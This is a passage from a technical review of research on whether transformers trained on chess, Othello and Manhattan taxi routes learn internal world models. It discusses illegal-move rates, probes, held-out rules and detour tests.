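The rise from about 39% to 86% is good evidence that the Lichess model's success depends on staying near positions human players reach. This fits the detour results in Othello, where the tournament network failed once random moves interrupted its play.

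This result doesn't show that random games would have been better training data. Balogh and Jelasity give no figures for the random-play models after the same 20, 40 or 60 moves. The model trained on 10 million random games fails 97% of the time after ten moves from its own training data. The Lichess model fails less often than that by this measure, even after 60 random moves, though wrong endings account for about half of the random-play model's failures.

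The random openings are longer than the original ones as well as less familiar, so a model might fail more often just because it has a longer history to track. Testing with 60-move openings from real Lichess games would separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity.

*Chess-World-Model* controls for length by testing models on random games cut to the lengths of human ones, as well as on ordinary random games. Accuracy on human games largely levels off once the models have about 18 million parameters, but accuracy on the shortened random games still differs between architectures at about 43 million. So length isn't the only thing that makes random games harder.

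These models' remaining errors on random play suggest that human games can leave gaps in what a model learns about the board, even when the labels are perfect. The models have the correct board as a label at every step, so they don't have to tell bad moves from illegal ones. Unfamiliar moves don't explain the errors either, since every move in the random test games also occurs in the training data.

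### Whether the predictions depend on the probed board

If a model predicts illegal moves because it represents the board incorrectly, then disrupting that representation should be an effective attack. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with an attacker that plays whichever legal move makes the probe's reconstruction of the board least accurate. The attack increases the probe's errors, but it succeeds in only 54% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games and about 6% against the Lichess model. An opponent that moves at random succeeds more often against both models.

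Of the illegal moves that the attack led to, only 14% of those by the model trained on 10 million random games would have been legal on the board that the probe read, and 19% of those by the Lichess model. The probe's mistakes therefore can't explain most of the illegal moves. The share was higher, at 39%, for the model trained on 500,000 random games.

Another training objective adds the board as a second target. The model still predicts the next token, while a linear probe on its last layer learns to predict the board, and training adjusts the model to improve both predictions. This raises the probe's piece accuracy to almost 100% for the large datasets, but that isn't enough to make the model's predictions legal. The main attack still succeeds in 98% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games and about 35% against the Lichess model, compared with 97% and 39% without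 the second target.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models. They probed only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect, so their evidence supports this conclusion only for that layer. The models could still use a board representation in the middle layers to make their predictions.

They also compare the direction of activation change that would improve the probe's reading with the direction that would improve the next-token prediction. The two are almost perpendicular in every model, which they take as evidence that the tasks use separate parts of the representation. This evidence is fairly weak, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of these networks, are also almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

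Editing these models' activations at several layers would be a more direct test. Other researchers can do this because all 48 GPT-2 and LLaMA models and 24 probes can be downloaded from Hugging Face's *chess-models*. They could also run the random-play models from the same random openings as the Lichess model.

### Training on every legal move

To help models of skilled play tell bad moves from illegal ones, Balogh and Jelasity use an objective that replaces the recorded move with all the legal ones. The model learns two distributions, one for each square of a move. It should first give equal probability to every square with a piece that can move. Once the starting square is known, it should give equal probability to every square that this piece can reach. The target probability of moving from $u$ to $v$ is therefore

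$$\frac{1}{|U(s)|} \times \frac{1}{|V(s,u)|},$$

where $U(s)$ is the set of possible starting squares and $V(s,u)$ the set of destinations from $u$. If a player can move only a king with one legal move and a queen with fifteen, the king's move gets a probability of 1/2 and each queen move 1/30.

The positions still come from the same games, so the objective changes the action labels without changing the state coverage. This helps distinguish whether random games help because they show more legal moves in each position or because they reach more kinds of position. It doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the model is trained with the starting square the player chose and so learns only that piece's destinations. If strong players don't move a piece in some kind of position, the data show that it can move but not where it can go.

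With the new objective, the Lichess model fails in 91% of games against a random opponent, up from 11% with next-token training. But these games are also much longer, lasting 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening, compared with 50 before. The model now treats all legal moves alike, so it rarely wins, and most of its games approach or pass move 150. Balogh and Jelasity plot failures against the move number and find that many models, especially those trained on large datasets with this objective, suddenly become unreliable beyond that point.

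They interpret this collapse as a sign that the models don't represent the board independently of the length of the game. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest game. A model could track the board well and still fail when it receives these untrained vectors. The LLaMA models encode position differently and can sometimes predict legal moves beyond move 150, especially with the new objective, although they too fail more often past that point.

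The number of illegal moves per reply is again more informative. This table shows the earlier calculation redone for the new objective, with the same random opponent and the same uncertainty about failures beyond move 150.

| Training games | Games with a failure | Average moves | Illegal move | Illegal moves per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 97.5% | 81 | 76.2% | 18.9 |
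| Millionbase, 500,000 | 99.4% | 49 | 98.9% | 40.0 |
| Random, 10 million | 87.4% | 131 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 91.3% | 129 | 17.8% | 2.8 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 91.4% | 132 | 15.1% | 2.3 |

Models trained on random games now do better at both dataset sizes. With 500,000 games, the random-play model makes fewer than half as many illegal moves per reply as the Millionbase model. The model trained on 10 million random games also does better than the Lichess model, which was trained on 60% more games.

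Balogh and Jelasity argue that the new objective teaches the rules better than next-token training, because attacks usually take longer to succeed. The results for illegal moves per reply are more mixed. The rate falls for the large Stockfish and random-play models, but it rises slightly for the Lichess model and also rises for both models trained on 500,000 games. The new objective also changes the test, because a model of skilled play no longer answers the random opponent with sensible moves, as it does after next-token training. Both sides instead play more or less arbitrary legal moves, and the game soon reaches positions that no skilled player would produce.

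On unseen Lichess games, the Lichess model with the new objective predicts only about 0.2 illegal moves per 1,000. Against a random opponent, its rate is about ten times as high. The rate does not rise for the model trained on 10 million random games, which predicts about 1.5 illegal moves per 1,000 on unseen random games and 0.9 against the random opponent. Since the labels follow the same scheme in both cases, the most likely reason for the Lichess model's extra errors is that human games cover too few of the positions that random play reaches.

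## When part of the game never appears in training

A set of games by skilled players leaves out positions only because the players avoid them, so it is hard to say exactly what a model trained on it has missed. In the following experiments, researchers removed a known part of a game from training and then tested the model on that part. The model's score depends on how much of the missing knowledge it could learn from the remaining games.

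### Othello without one of its four openings

Black can open an Othello game with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Li and colleagues generated 20 million random games that never open with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. The network trained on these games ranked an illegal move first 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on all four openings. Li and colleagues don't say whether they measured the 0.02% only on games that open with C5 or on the usual mix of validation games. If they used the usual mix, about a quarter of the games opened with C5, so the error rate on those games was at most about 0.1%.

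*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that this result rules out simple recall of the training games. But the gap is mild, partly because of the board's symmetry. Rose explains in *4 intro to openings* that Black's four first moves are theoretically equivalent. Reflecting or rotating the board turns any game that opens with C5 into one that opens with D6, E3 or F4. The missing games are therefore no harder than the others, but the network can't simply reflect what it has learned, because its tokens don't show which squares mirror each other.

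Positions that several openings share help more directly. The sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board. In both, Black's first move captures the disc on D5, White's reply takes it back, and Black's second move captures it again. The second sequence was still in the training data, and every continuation of the first is also a legal continuation of the second. In the 2025 forum thread *Symmetry for 8x8 board games*, Whittington counted about 28 million move sequences of up to ten moves but only 14 million different positions. Different sequences therefore often reach the same position even early in the game, though the count doesn't show how many of these positions link C5 to the other openings.

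The training data also included millions of examples of players moving to C5 later in the game. The network therefore had to process a familiar move in an unfamiliar place in the move list, but its training data covered every rule of Othello.

### Chess games without a check

Check is a situation in chess that has its own rule, and researchers can remove it completely from the training data. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and they must end the attack at once by moving the king, capturing the attacking piece, or blocking the attack with another piece. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs. These games make up 9.1% of their Lichess games and average 43 moves, compared with 70 for the rest. They also contain no checkmates, so the models never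 encountered a position in training where the player to move was in check.

Marosi and Antal then tested the models at the first check in 1,704 new games. The table compares the smallest and largest of their four model sizes with models trained on ordinary games.

| Measure | No checks, 9.7M parameters | Ordinary games, 9.7M | No checks, 163M | Ordinary games, 163M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the move played first among the legal replies | 65.2% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 70.3% |
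| Probability on legal replies | 45.3% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 90.3% |
| Prefers a legal block to an unsafe move by the same piece | 77.2% | 96.3% | 82.5% | 97.3% |
| Prefers the legal move on both of two matched boards | 64.6% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 96.9% |

The models trained without checks do almost as well as the others on the first measure. Across all four sizes, they give the move actually played the top rank in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. Always choosing the legal move that is most common in general would score 40.5%, so the models' choices depend on the position. But this measure excludes illegal moves, so a model can score well without recognising which moves are legal. On the second measure, which includes illegal moves, the models trained without checks do much worse, putting only about half of their probability on legal replies.

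The matched boards test whether a model can tell which move ends a particular check. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a knight on f3 that can move to e5 or d2. If a black rook gives check from e8 along an open file, moving the knight to e5 blocks the check, but moving it to d2 doesn't. If a black bishop gives check from b4 instead, only d2 blocks it. A model that always prefers the same knight move will be right on only one board, so it scores zero. Guessing independently on each board would get both right 25% of the time.

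A score of 65–78% is therefore good evidence that the models learned something about defending a king, even though no king was ever in check in their training data. Some positions appear in many of the 18,701 pairs, which could distort the average. When Marosi and Antal used each game in at most one pair, the range fell to 57–72%, still above guessing.

Ordinary moves probably provide clues about how check works. Even in games without checks, a king never steps onto an attacked square, and a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from an attack, never moves out of the way. Representing which squares the opponent attacks and which lines lead to the king could therefore help a model predict these games.

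Marosi and Antal matched the two groups of models by how well they predicted moves before the first check, so the groups received different amounts of training. To reach a similar level, the three smaller models trained without checks processed 600 million tokens, compared with 200 million for those trained on ordinary games. The results therefore show what a model can infer once it predicts the rest of the game about as well as a model trained on ordinary games. A model with less training would probably infer less. The comparison also includes only one model trained without checks at each size.

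### Practice with one kind of check

The rule that no move may leave the player's own king under attack covers all of these cases. It keeps kings off attacked squares, restricts how pinned pieces move, and determines which replies to a check are legal. A person who had inferred this rule from games without checks would need no further examples to know which replies are legal. The models assigned low probability to legal replies, which suggests that they had learned something narrower.

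Marosi and Antal tested this by further training their smallest model, which had been trained without checks, on small sets of 3,072 examples each. One set contained only replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. Another contained only positions where every legal reply is a block. The table shows how much probability the model then put on legal moves in new positions of each kind.

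| Practice | Knight checks | Only blocks are legal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 39% |
| Replies to knight checks | 90% | 35% |
| Forced blocks | 55% | 89% |
| First checks of any kind | 86% | 62% |
| Ordinary moves | 62% | 35% |
| Knight replies assigned to the wrong positions | 14% | 2% |

Practice with knight checks raised the model's performance on knight checks but not on forced blocks, where it fell slightly from 39% to 35%. Practice with ordinary moves caused the same decline, so the decline isn't specific to knight checks. Practice with forced blocks didn't improve performance on knight checks.

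If the model had learned the general rule from either set, it should have improved on both kinds of check. The knight examples may have taught it something closer to "move the king or capture the attacker". This would also explain why the knight examples raised the probability it gave to legal moves from 44% to 58% in positions where a block is one of the legal replies, since those other replies are also legal in many of those positions.

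The test had one run for each training set and only 92 positions with forced blocks. The choice of test positions can't explain differences this large, but a larger model, or one with more training, might generalise better.

### Hiding the answers but keeping the games

In a separate group of experiments, Marosi and Antal kept the checks in the games but excluded the replies from the training loss. Their models still received every reply in the move history when predicting later moves, but were never trained to predict the replies themselves.

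At the first check of a game, these models put 43–45% of their probability on legal replies and ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 62–71% of matched pairs. They did no better than the models that never encountered a check, although those models had more training. The models therefore seem to have learned little from the history alone about how to reply to a check.

Marosi and Antal's 64-million-parameter model learned quickly once they put the replies back into the training loss. Beforehand, it put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king weren't in check. After about a million tokens, this had fallen to 14%, with most of the difference going to king moves. A new model would need more than a hundred times as many tokens to meet Marosi and Antal's standard for responding to checks.

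The model could already choose sensibly among the legal replies, and its ranking of them hardly changed during this time. It mainly had to learn that it must play one of them. The rest of the game is misleading on this point, because a player may legally ignore an attack on any piece except the king.

To check whether a partly trained model would learn any new rule this quickly, Marosi and Antal also taught their models a false rule, in which a fixed scrambling of the move labels replaced each correct reply with another move. New models learned the true and false rules at nearly the same speed. But models that had already trained on the rest of the game needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. The chess they had already learned therefore helped them learn the true rule.

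Much of this knowledge seems to come from positions in which the king is not in check but a careless move would expose it. When Marosi and Antal also hid the answers in those positions, their estimate of how much the rest of the data contributed fell by 63%. Hiding the answers in random positions reduced the estimate by only 19% or 33%, depending on how many they hid.

A model can't follow Othello's passing rule at all without examples of passing. Players must pass when they have no legal move and can't pass otherwise, and Marosi and Antal's Othello data include a special token for this. When they hid the answers for positions with no legal move, the token was never the correct answer in training, so the model had no reason to predict it, even if it recognised that a player had no moves. After they restored the answers, the models learned to pass within about eight weight updates, which suggests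 that the models could already recognise most of these positions and only had to connect them to the token.

### Familiar pieces on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied training data that left out unusual boards but none of the game's rules. Their 270-million-parameter transformer receives the current position, without earlier moves, as a FEN string, a standard line of text that gives the piece on every square, the player to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. It learned to predict the move that Stockfish ranked best in each position.

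Like Maia-3, this model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from moves. Errors in that reconstruction may partly explain why Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model failed more often after random openings. The FEN model's results can show whether the rules it learned generalise to unusual boards, but not whether a move-only model could reconstruct those boards.

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In each removed position, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. This can only happen after a pawn promotes. The table shows how often the model's top move was legal.

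| Test positions | Legal top moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Artificial boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% |

The model handles most of these positions well. A third queen moves like the first, and the training data contain many queen moves, so the model can apply a familiar rule. A pinned piece appeared in 342 of the puzzles, and all four of the model's errors on the puzzles were attempts to move one. Those moves follow the rule for the piece itself but expose the king. Four errors are weak evidence, but they suggest that the rule against exposing the king, which depends on several pieces at once, is harder to apply on an unusual board than the rules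 for how each piece moves.

The Chess960 result is less impressive than it looks. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game begins but leaves the pawns in their usual places, so the usual first pawn moves are legal in every starting position. The model chose one of these moves in 851 of the 959 starting positions, and in 695 of those 851 it moved the pawn on c2 or d2 forward two squares. Of the other 108 predictions, 74 were legal knight moves and 34, nearly a third, were illegal.

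The model also played whole games of Chess960, in which 99.36% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. But Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, and by then many pieces would have left their unusual starting squares, so the starting positions are the harder test. If most of the 34 illegal moves were attempts to move a knight from b1 or g1, where White's knights normally begin, the model may have relied on where pieces usually stand instead of on the position it was given. Mészáros and colleagues don't list these moves, but other researchers could check using the published model.

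## Manhattan routes: shortest paths against random walks

A program can generate any kind of route between any two points on a street map, so researchers can change how routes are chosen while keeping the map the same. Vafa and colleagues compared models trained on shortest paths through Manhattan with models trained on random walks. All of the models looked nearly perfect on the usual tests, but on stricter tests the models trained on shortest paths did far worse than those trained on random walks.

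### From taxi trips to compass directions

The researchers started with records of about 15 million New York taxi rides from early 2014. They removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, which left about 3.4 million trips, and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest of 4,580 intersections. The map has 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. Each street is labeled with one of eight compass directions, and no two exits from an intersection share a label, so a starting point and a list of directions determine the whole route.

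A training sequence might read "820, 1511, E, E, N, end", where 820 is the origin and 1511 is the destination. The numbers don't indicate where the intersections are, so a model has to infer the layout from the directions. An average intersection has just over two exits, so a random guess among the eight directions would be legal about 27% of the time.

For the first dataset, Vafa and colleagues computed the shortest path for each taxi trip. For the noisy version, they made 50 copies of the map and lengthened each street in each copy by a random amount, drawn from a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal the street's original length. If the lengths are in metres, a 100-metre street becomes about 200 metres, with a standard deviation of 10, so the relative lengths of streets change by only about 5%. That can still change which route is shortest, because many staircase routes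 in a grid are almost equally long. Each trip yielded about ten distinct routes, but they would rarely lead away from the destination.

Each random walk starts at a random intersection, takes a random legal turn at every step, and has a random length between 3 and 100. Its destination is wherever it stops. The random walks don't use the taxi trips.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
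|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Tokens in the dataset | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
| Weights in the selected model | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large transformer on each dataset and kept the one that predicted new routes better. No test trip has both the same origin and the same destination as a training trip.

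Writing the destination at the front changes what a model of random walks has to predict. Suppose a walk has reached intersection $v$ after $t$ turns, its destination is $D$, and it hasn't ended yet. The probability of a legal turn $a$ is then proportional to

$$R(v_a, D, t+1),$$

where $v_a$ is the intersection that the turn leads to and $R$ is the chance that a walk there after $t+1$ turns will end at $D$. The legal turns are therefore not equally likely. When few steps remain, a turn away from the destination can become very rare. To predict these walks perfectly, a model needs to know how the streets connect the current intersection to the destination, as well as which turns are legal.

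### Near-perfect on the usual tests

The table lists the usual tests above the stricter ones. The position probe is linear and predicts the current intersection from the last layer.

| Measure | Untrained | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality rate | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of position probe | 10% | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
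| Distinction precision | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The legality rates are rounded, and none of the models is perfect. From the first two rows alone, though, all three models appear to have learned the map, and the kind of route appears to matter little.

Low distinction recall is weaker evidence against the two shortest-path models than it looks, as it was for the tournament Othello network. Most of the test's separating sequences include a turn that no shortest path takes, and a model that predicts shortest paths well would reject such a turn even if its internal map were flawless.

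Compression is biased towards random-walk histories, but it is still a fairer test because a perfect predictor of shortest paths would make the same predictions after any two shortest-path histories that reach the same state.

The shortest-path model's compression score is low, at 0.10, because most pairs fail almost at once and only a few pass reliably, not because the test is strict. The model scores 0.14 with ten sampled continuations, 0.12 with twenty and 0.10 with thirty. If failures were rare and equally likely for every pair, the score would fall from 0.14 with ten continuations to below 0.003 with thirty.

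Vafa and colleagues also found that this model does worse at intersections with more two-way streets, possibly because a shortest path never doubles back. A model that had learned "don't turn back" as a shortcut would allow different turns depending on which street the driver arrived by, even though the legal turns are the same.

### Telling states apart but splitting histories

The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly but treats half of the pairs of equivalent histories as different. This is possible because the model can pass the distinction test within a few turns, while the compression test covers the rest of the trip.

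To test distinction, Vafa and colleagues draw two states at random and look for sequences of up to five turns that are legal from one state but not the other. Two random intersections in Manhattan usually allow different turns, either immediately or within a few blocks, so a model that knows the legal turns around each intersection can tell them apart. Neighbouring corners with the same exits would be harder to distinguish, but random draws seldom produce such pairs.

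The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, so its predictions after two different routes to the same intersection agree about which turns can come next. The predictions disagree later in the trip, when the probability of a legal turn falls below the threshold after one route but not the other.

With continuations of about 50 tokens, each pair involves as many checks as in the Othello example. A model that failed only one check in 2,200, independently, would therefore fail half of its pairs. So a score of 0.50 is compatible with two histories leading to nearly the same forecasts almost everywhere. This fits what Beckmann and colleagues found, that both histories in a failing pair decode to the right intersection.

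### How much depends on the threshold

Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with thresholds other than 0.01. They used smaller samples, so the scores at 0.01 differ slightly from those above.

| Threshold | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
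| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Lowering the threshold raises compression, because fewer legal turns fall below it after one of the histories. Lowering it too far ruins recall, because illegal turns then exceed it too. For the random-walk model, this happens as the threshold drops from one in ten thousand to one in a million, so the model probably assigns most illegal turns probabilities in that range.

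Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold, which is strictly true because none gets perfect scores. But at a threshold of 0.0001 the random-walk model scores 0.79 and 0.97, which indicates a much better map than "fails half the time" implies. The results are similar under another rule, which accepts the most probable tokens until they add up to 99.9% of the probability. The random-walk model then scores 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on recall, while the shortest-path model scores 0.31 and 0.22. The advantage of random walks therefore doesn't depend on choosing a threshold of 0.01, but how far the random-walk model falls short of perfect scores does.

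The compression score can also reward a model that has learned almost nothing, because such a model can consistently give the same wrong forecasts after both histories. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training and found a score of 0.40 after 200 weight updates, when fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on the map. The score then fell to zero and climbed back to 0.48 by the end. Small differences between poor models, such as the gap between 0.10 for exact shortest paths and 0.05 for noisy ones, therefore mean little.

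*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) keeps the 0.01 threshold on the same routes but defines compression as the share of continuations that pass, not the share of pairs in which all continuations pass. If its scores follow that definition, they would be higher than under the earlier one for the same model.

### Redrawing the map from a model's routes

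Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had the model generate a route for each. An algorithm then inferred the streets from these routes, with the intersections fixed at their real locations.

The algorithm follows each route one direction at a time. If its map already has a street with that label at the current intersection, it takes that street. If not, but the real Manhattan has one, it adds the real street to its map. If neither exists, it invents a street to whichever intersection within half a mile lets it follow the rest of the route for longest. It allows at most four exits per intersection, and it gives up on a route that needs a fifth or ends in the wrong place. Routes that are legal in the real city can therefore add only real streets.

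The random-walk model's map is a tangle. Some streets have a northwest label but run east, and others would have to be flyovers crossing several blocks. The algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Loosening the limits to eight exits per intersection and a mile per street still left out 1,323 routes and produced a similar tangle. The maps for the other two models are also tangled.

These trips are harder than the ones in the usual tests because Vafa and colleagues drew the pairs of start and end points uniformly from the whole map. The share of valid routes drops from above 95% to about 75% for the shortest-path model, 65% for the noisy one and 80% for the random-walk model. They repeated the map reconstruction with 50,000 trips like those in training. More than 95% of the routes for these trips are valid, but the resulting maps were still incoherent.

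Occasional errors might also distort a map reconstructed from otherwise correct routes. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed the label of a random turn in some of them, matching the model's share of invalid routes. The map reconstructed from these corrupted routes is much closer to the real one than the model's map is. The control may even be biased in the model's favor, because the corrupted set, with 20% of its routes invalid, probably contained more illegal turns than the model's routes. When Beckmann and colleagues generated new routes between such pairs, only 8.5% of the random-walk model's routes contained an illegal turn, and many of the others failed to reach the destination.

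The control rules out isolated errors as the cause of a tangled drawing, but a model with a good map could still produce one by losing track of its position. When a single label is wrong, the rest of the route still fits the true next intersection, so the algorithm will usually draw a short street to the right place under the wrong name. But if a model with a perfect map continues as if it were eight blocks farther north, its next turn may be illegal, and the turns after that will fit the streets eight blocks away, so the algorithm will draw a flyover to that spot. A tangled drawing therefore shows that the model's errors aren't independent, but not whether they come from a wrong map or from losing track of position.

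### Detours

The detour test measures whether these results would matter to a driver. It works as it does for Othello, except that Vafa and colleagues also ensure that the destination stays reachable after each detour. Each cell in the table gives the share of routes that are valid, first with random detours and then with the lowest-ranked ones.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
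|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% / 99% | 96% / 96% | 99% / 99% |
| 1% | 69% / 66% | 52% / 64% | 99% / 100% |
| 10% | 8% / 6% | 3% / 4% | 100% / 100% |
| 50% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 97% / 93% |
| 75% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 74% / 51% |

The shortest-path routes in the training data average about 38 turns. At a detour rate of 1%, a route of that length has a 68% chance of containing no detour. The model completes 69% or 66% of its routes, so it seems to fail almost every time a detour occurs, even a single one. The noisy routes average about 52 turns and would have a 59% chance of containing no detour, which is also close to the observed completion rates of 52% and 64%. The standard errors at this detour rate are about 5 points, so these estimates are rough, but they make it unlikely that either model can usually recover.

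A detour rate of 10% barely affects the random-walk model, and the model still works when detours replace half of its turns. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the study, states that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That is true of the shortest-path models, but the random-walk model starts to fail often only when detours replace three quarters of its turns.

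As in Othello, the test favors the model trained on random data, because detours are out-of-distribution only for the other models. But a driver who takes a wrong turn still needs directions, so handling detours poorly is a weakness of training on goal-directed routes, regardless of what the model represents internally.

### Finding shortest paths with a poor map

On new trips without detours, 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model are the true shortest path. For the noisy model, 94% of routes are a shortest path on one of the 50 altered maps. It seems odd that a model could do this without representing the map.

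One reason is that a model can plan routes with much less than a full map. At each intersection, it needs only one good turn for the given destination. If the shortest path goes east from some corner, the model doesn't have to represent whether it could also have gone north. Detours expose this gap because they put the driver on streets the model would not have chosen.

The test trips are also less new than they seem. The end of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so a training trip from A to C through B also shows the best route from B to C. The training data contain roughly 112 million turns, and there are 21 million combinations of intersection and destination, so the average combination appears about five times. Even if no training trip runs from B to C, the training data may contain every turn on that route in other trips to C. Taxi trips, including the test trips, also cluster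 on the same popular streets and destinations, so the overlap is probably larger than the average implies.

Where the streets form a regular grid, a model could also count down the remaining displacement, as in the five-by-five grid. Vafa and colleagues didn't test how much of the 97% comes from overlap and how much from such rules. The drop to about 75% valid routes on uniformly drawn trips suggests that at least some of the 97% depends on the test trips being close to the training trips.

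### Quantity against coverage

The random-walk model had 31 times as many training routes as the shortest-path model, 39 times as many tokens and 17 times as many weights. On its own, this comparison would be as hard to interpret as the one between the two original Othello networks, but the noisy shortest paths make it much more informative.

More data of nearly the same kind barely improved the model's scores. The noisy shortest-paths dataset had ten times as many routes and fourteen times as many tokens as the exact one, and the model selected for it was much larger. Compression still fell from 0.10 to 0.05, recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, and the model handled detours no better.

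The noisy model and the random-walk model have the same architecture, but the noisy model was trained more. Its five passes total 8.4 billion tokens and about 3.2 million weight updates, compared with 4.7 billion tokens and 1.9 million updates for the random-walk model. The noisy model still does far worse on every strict test. The random-walk model's only advantage in quantity is that it had three times as many distinct routes.

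Model size doesn't explain the gap either. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network with 48 narrow layers on the same random walks. Not counting the vectors for tokens and positions, this network has almost exactly as many weights as the small shortest-path model. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on both. The small random-walk network scored 0.52 on compression, the same as the large one. When lowest-ranked detours replaced three quarters of the turns, it still reached the destination in 77.5% of routes, while the shortest-path model reached it in none.

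That network made six passes through the data, because Teoh and colleagues found that performance hadn't leveled off after one. In their own test, it had a compression score of 0.65. It is unclear why the two scores for apparently the same network differ. Either way, the original random-walk model was probably undertrained, so its results may understate what a model can learn from random walks.

Random walks include turns that shortest paths leave out. With 9,846 streets and 4,580 destinations, there are about 45 million combinations of a legal turn and a destination. Unless two routes tie for shortest, shortest paths show only one turn for each of the 21 million pairs of intersection and destination, so they can cover at most 47% of the combinations, however many paths a dataset contains. Even the smallest dataset shows the average street about 11,000 times, but it lacks examples of drivers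 taking a street that leads away from the shortest route. MIT's article suggests the same explanation, that random data contain a wider variety of next steps.

Noisy shortest paths raise the 47% limit, but only by adding turns that are almost as good as the best one, which is probably why they helped so little. Action diversity seems to matter when it includes the turns a sensible driver would avoid, because detours and separating sequences require those turns.

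One gap in the evidence is that none of these studies trained a model on 31 million or 2.9 million of the random walks, which would settle whether the number of routes matters. The Othello results give some reason to want this control, because one tenfold increase in random games barely helped a GPT-2 network and the next almost eliminated its errors. A threefold increase in routes could conceivably have a similarly large effect.

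The random walks also start anywhere on the map, while taxi trips favour busy areas, so state coverage and action diversity changed together. Training on random walks that start at taxi pickups, or on shortest paths between all 21 million pairs of intersections, would separate the two. Random walks do not improve coverage in every respect, because they give the model little training on long trips across the city. They wander so much that, according to Beckmann and colleagues, the typical walk ends only nine moves from its origin by the most direct route, whereas the typical pair of points in the map-drawing exercise is 32 moves apart.

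## Inside the Manhattan models: the stored map and the errors that remain

The tangled map drawn from the large random-walk model's routes could arise because the model has stored the wrong streets or because it loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's activations and found that it represents most of Manhattan correctly, and that its illegal turns come mainly from losing track of its position. They also tested both shortest-path models and found that these represent the city much more poorly.

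### Intersections

To find how the model represents an intersection $v$, Beckmann and colleagues average its activations over many visits to $v$, which gives a vector $c_v$. They then subtract the overall average $\bar{c}$, leaving a direction

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

that captures what is particular to $v$. To decode a position on a new ride, they pick the intersection whose average is nearest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this gives the right intersection 99.7% of the time. Of the 4,497 intersections that appear in the test rides, 99.6% decode correctly on at least 90% of visits.

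An intervention shows that the model uses these directions. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T. When a ride reaches X, the researchers subtract X's direction from the activations at layer 11 and add T's. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction changes to east. In 200 sampled cases of this kind, the edit succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% when it used the directions of random intersections. Without an edit, the model never made the target move its top prediction.

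### Streets

A map must record where each street leads as well as which intersections exist. In the steering test, Beckmann and colleagues use a short prompt whose activations they have averaged over many rides, so that it describes no particular route. They add the direction for one intersection, feed in a legal move such as "N", and check which intersection's direction grows most at the next step. The correct neighbour's direction grows most for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested and is among the top five for 93.3%.

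They also trained a linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict, from an ordinary ride, the intersection that the move would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections held out from their training. This figure may make the model look slightly better than it is, because the directions also encode latitude and longitude ($R^2 = 0.988$ on held-out intersections). A probe for "north" could therefore partly work by shifting the coordinates and finding the nearest match. The steering test doesn't have this problem because it fits nothing to the streets.

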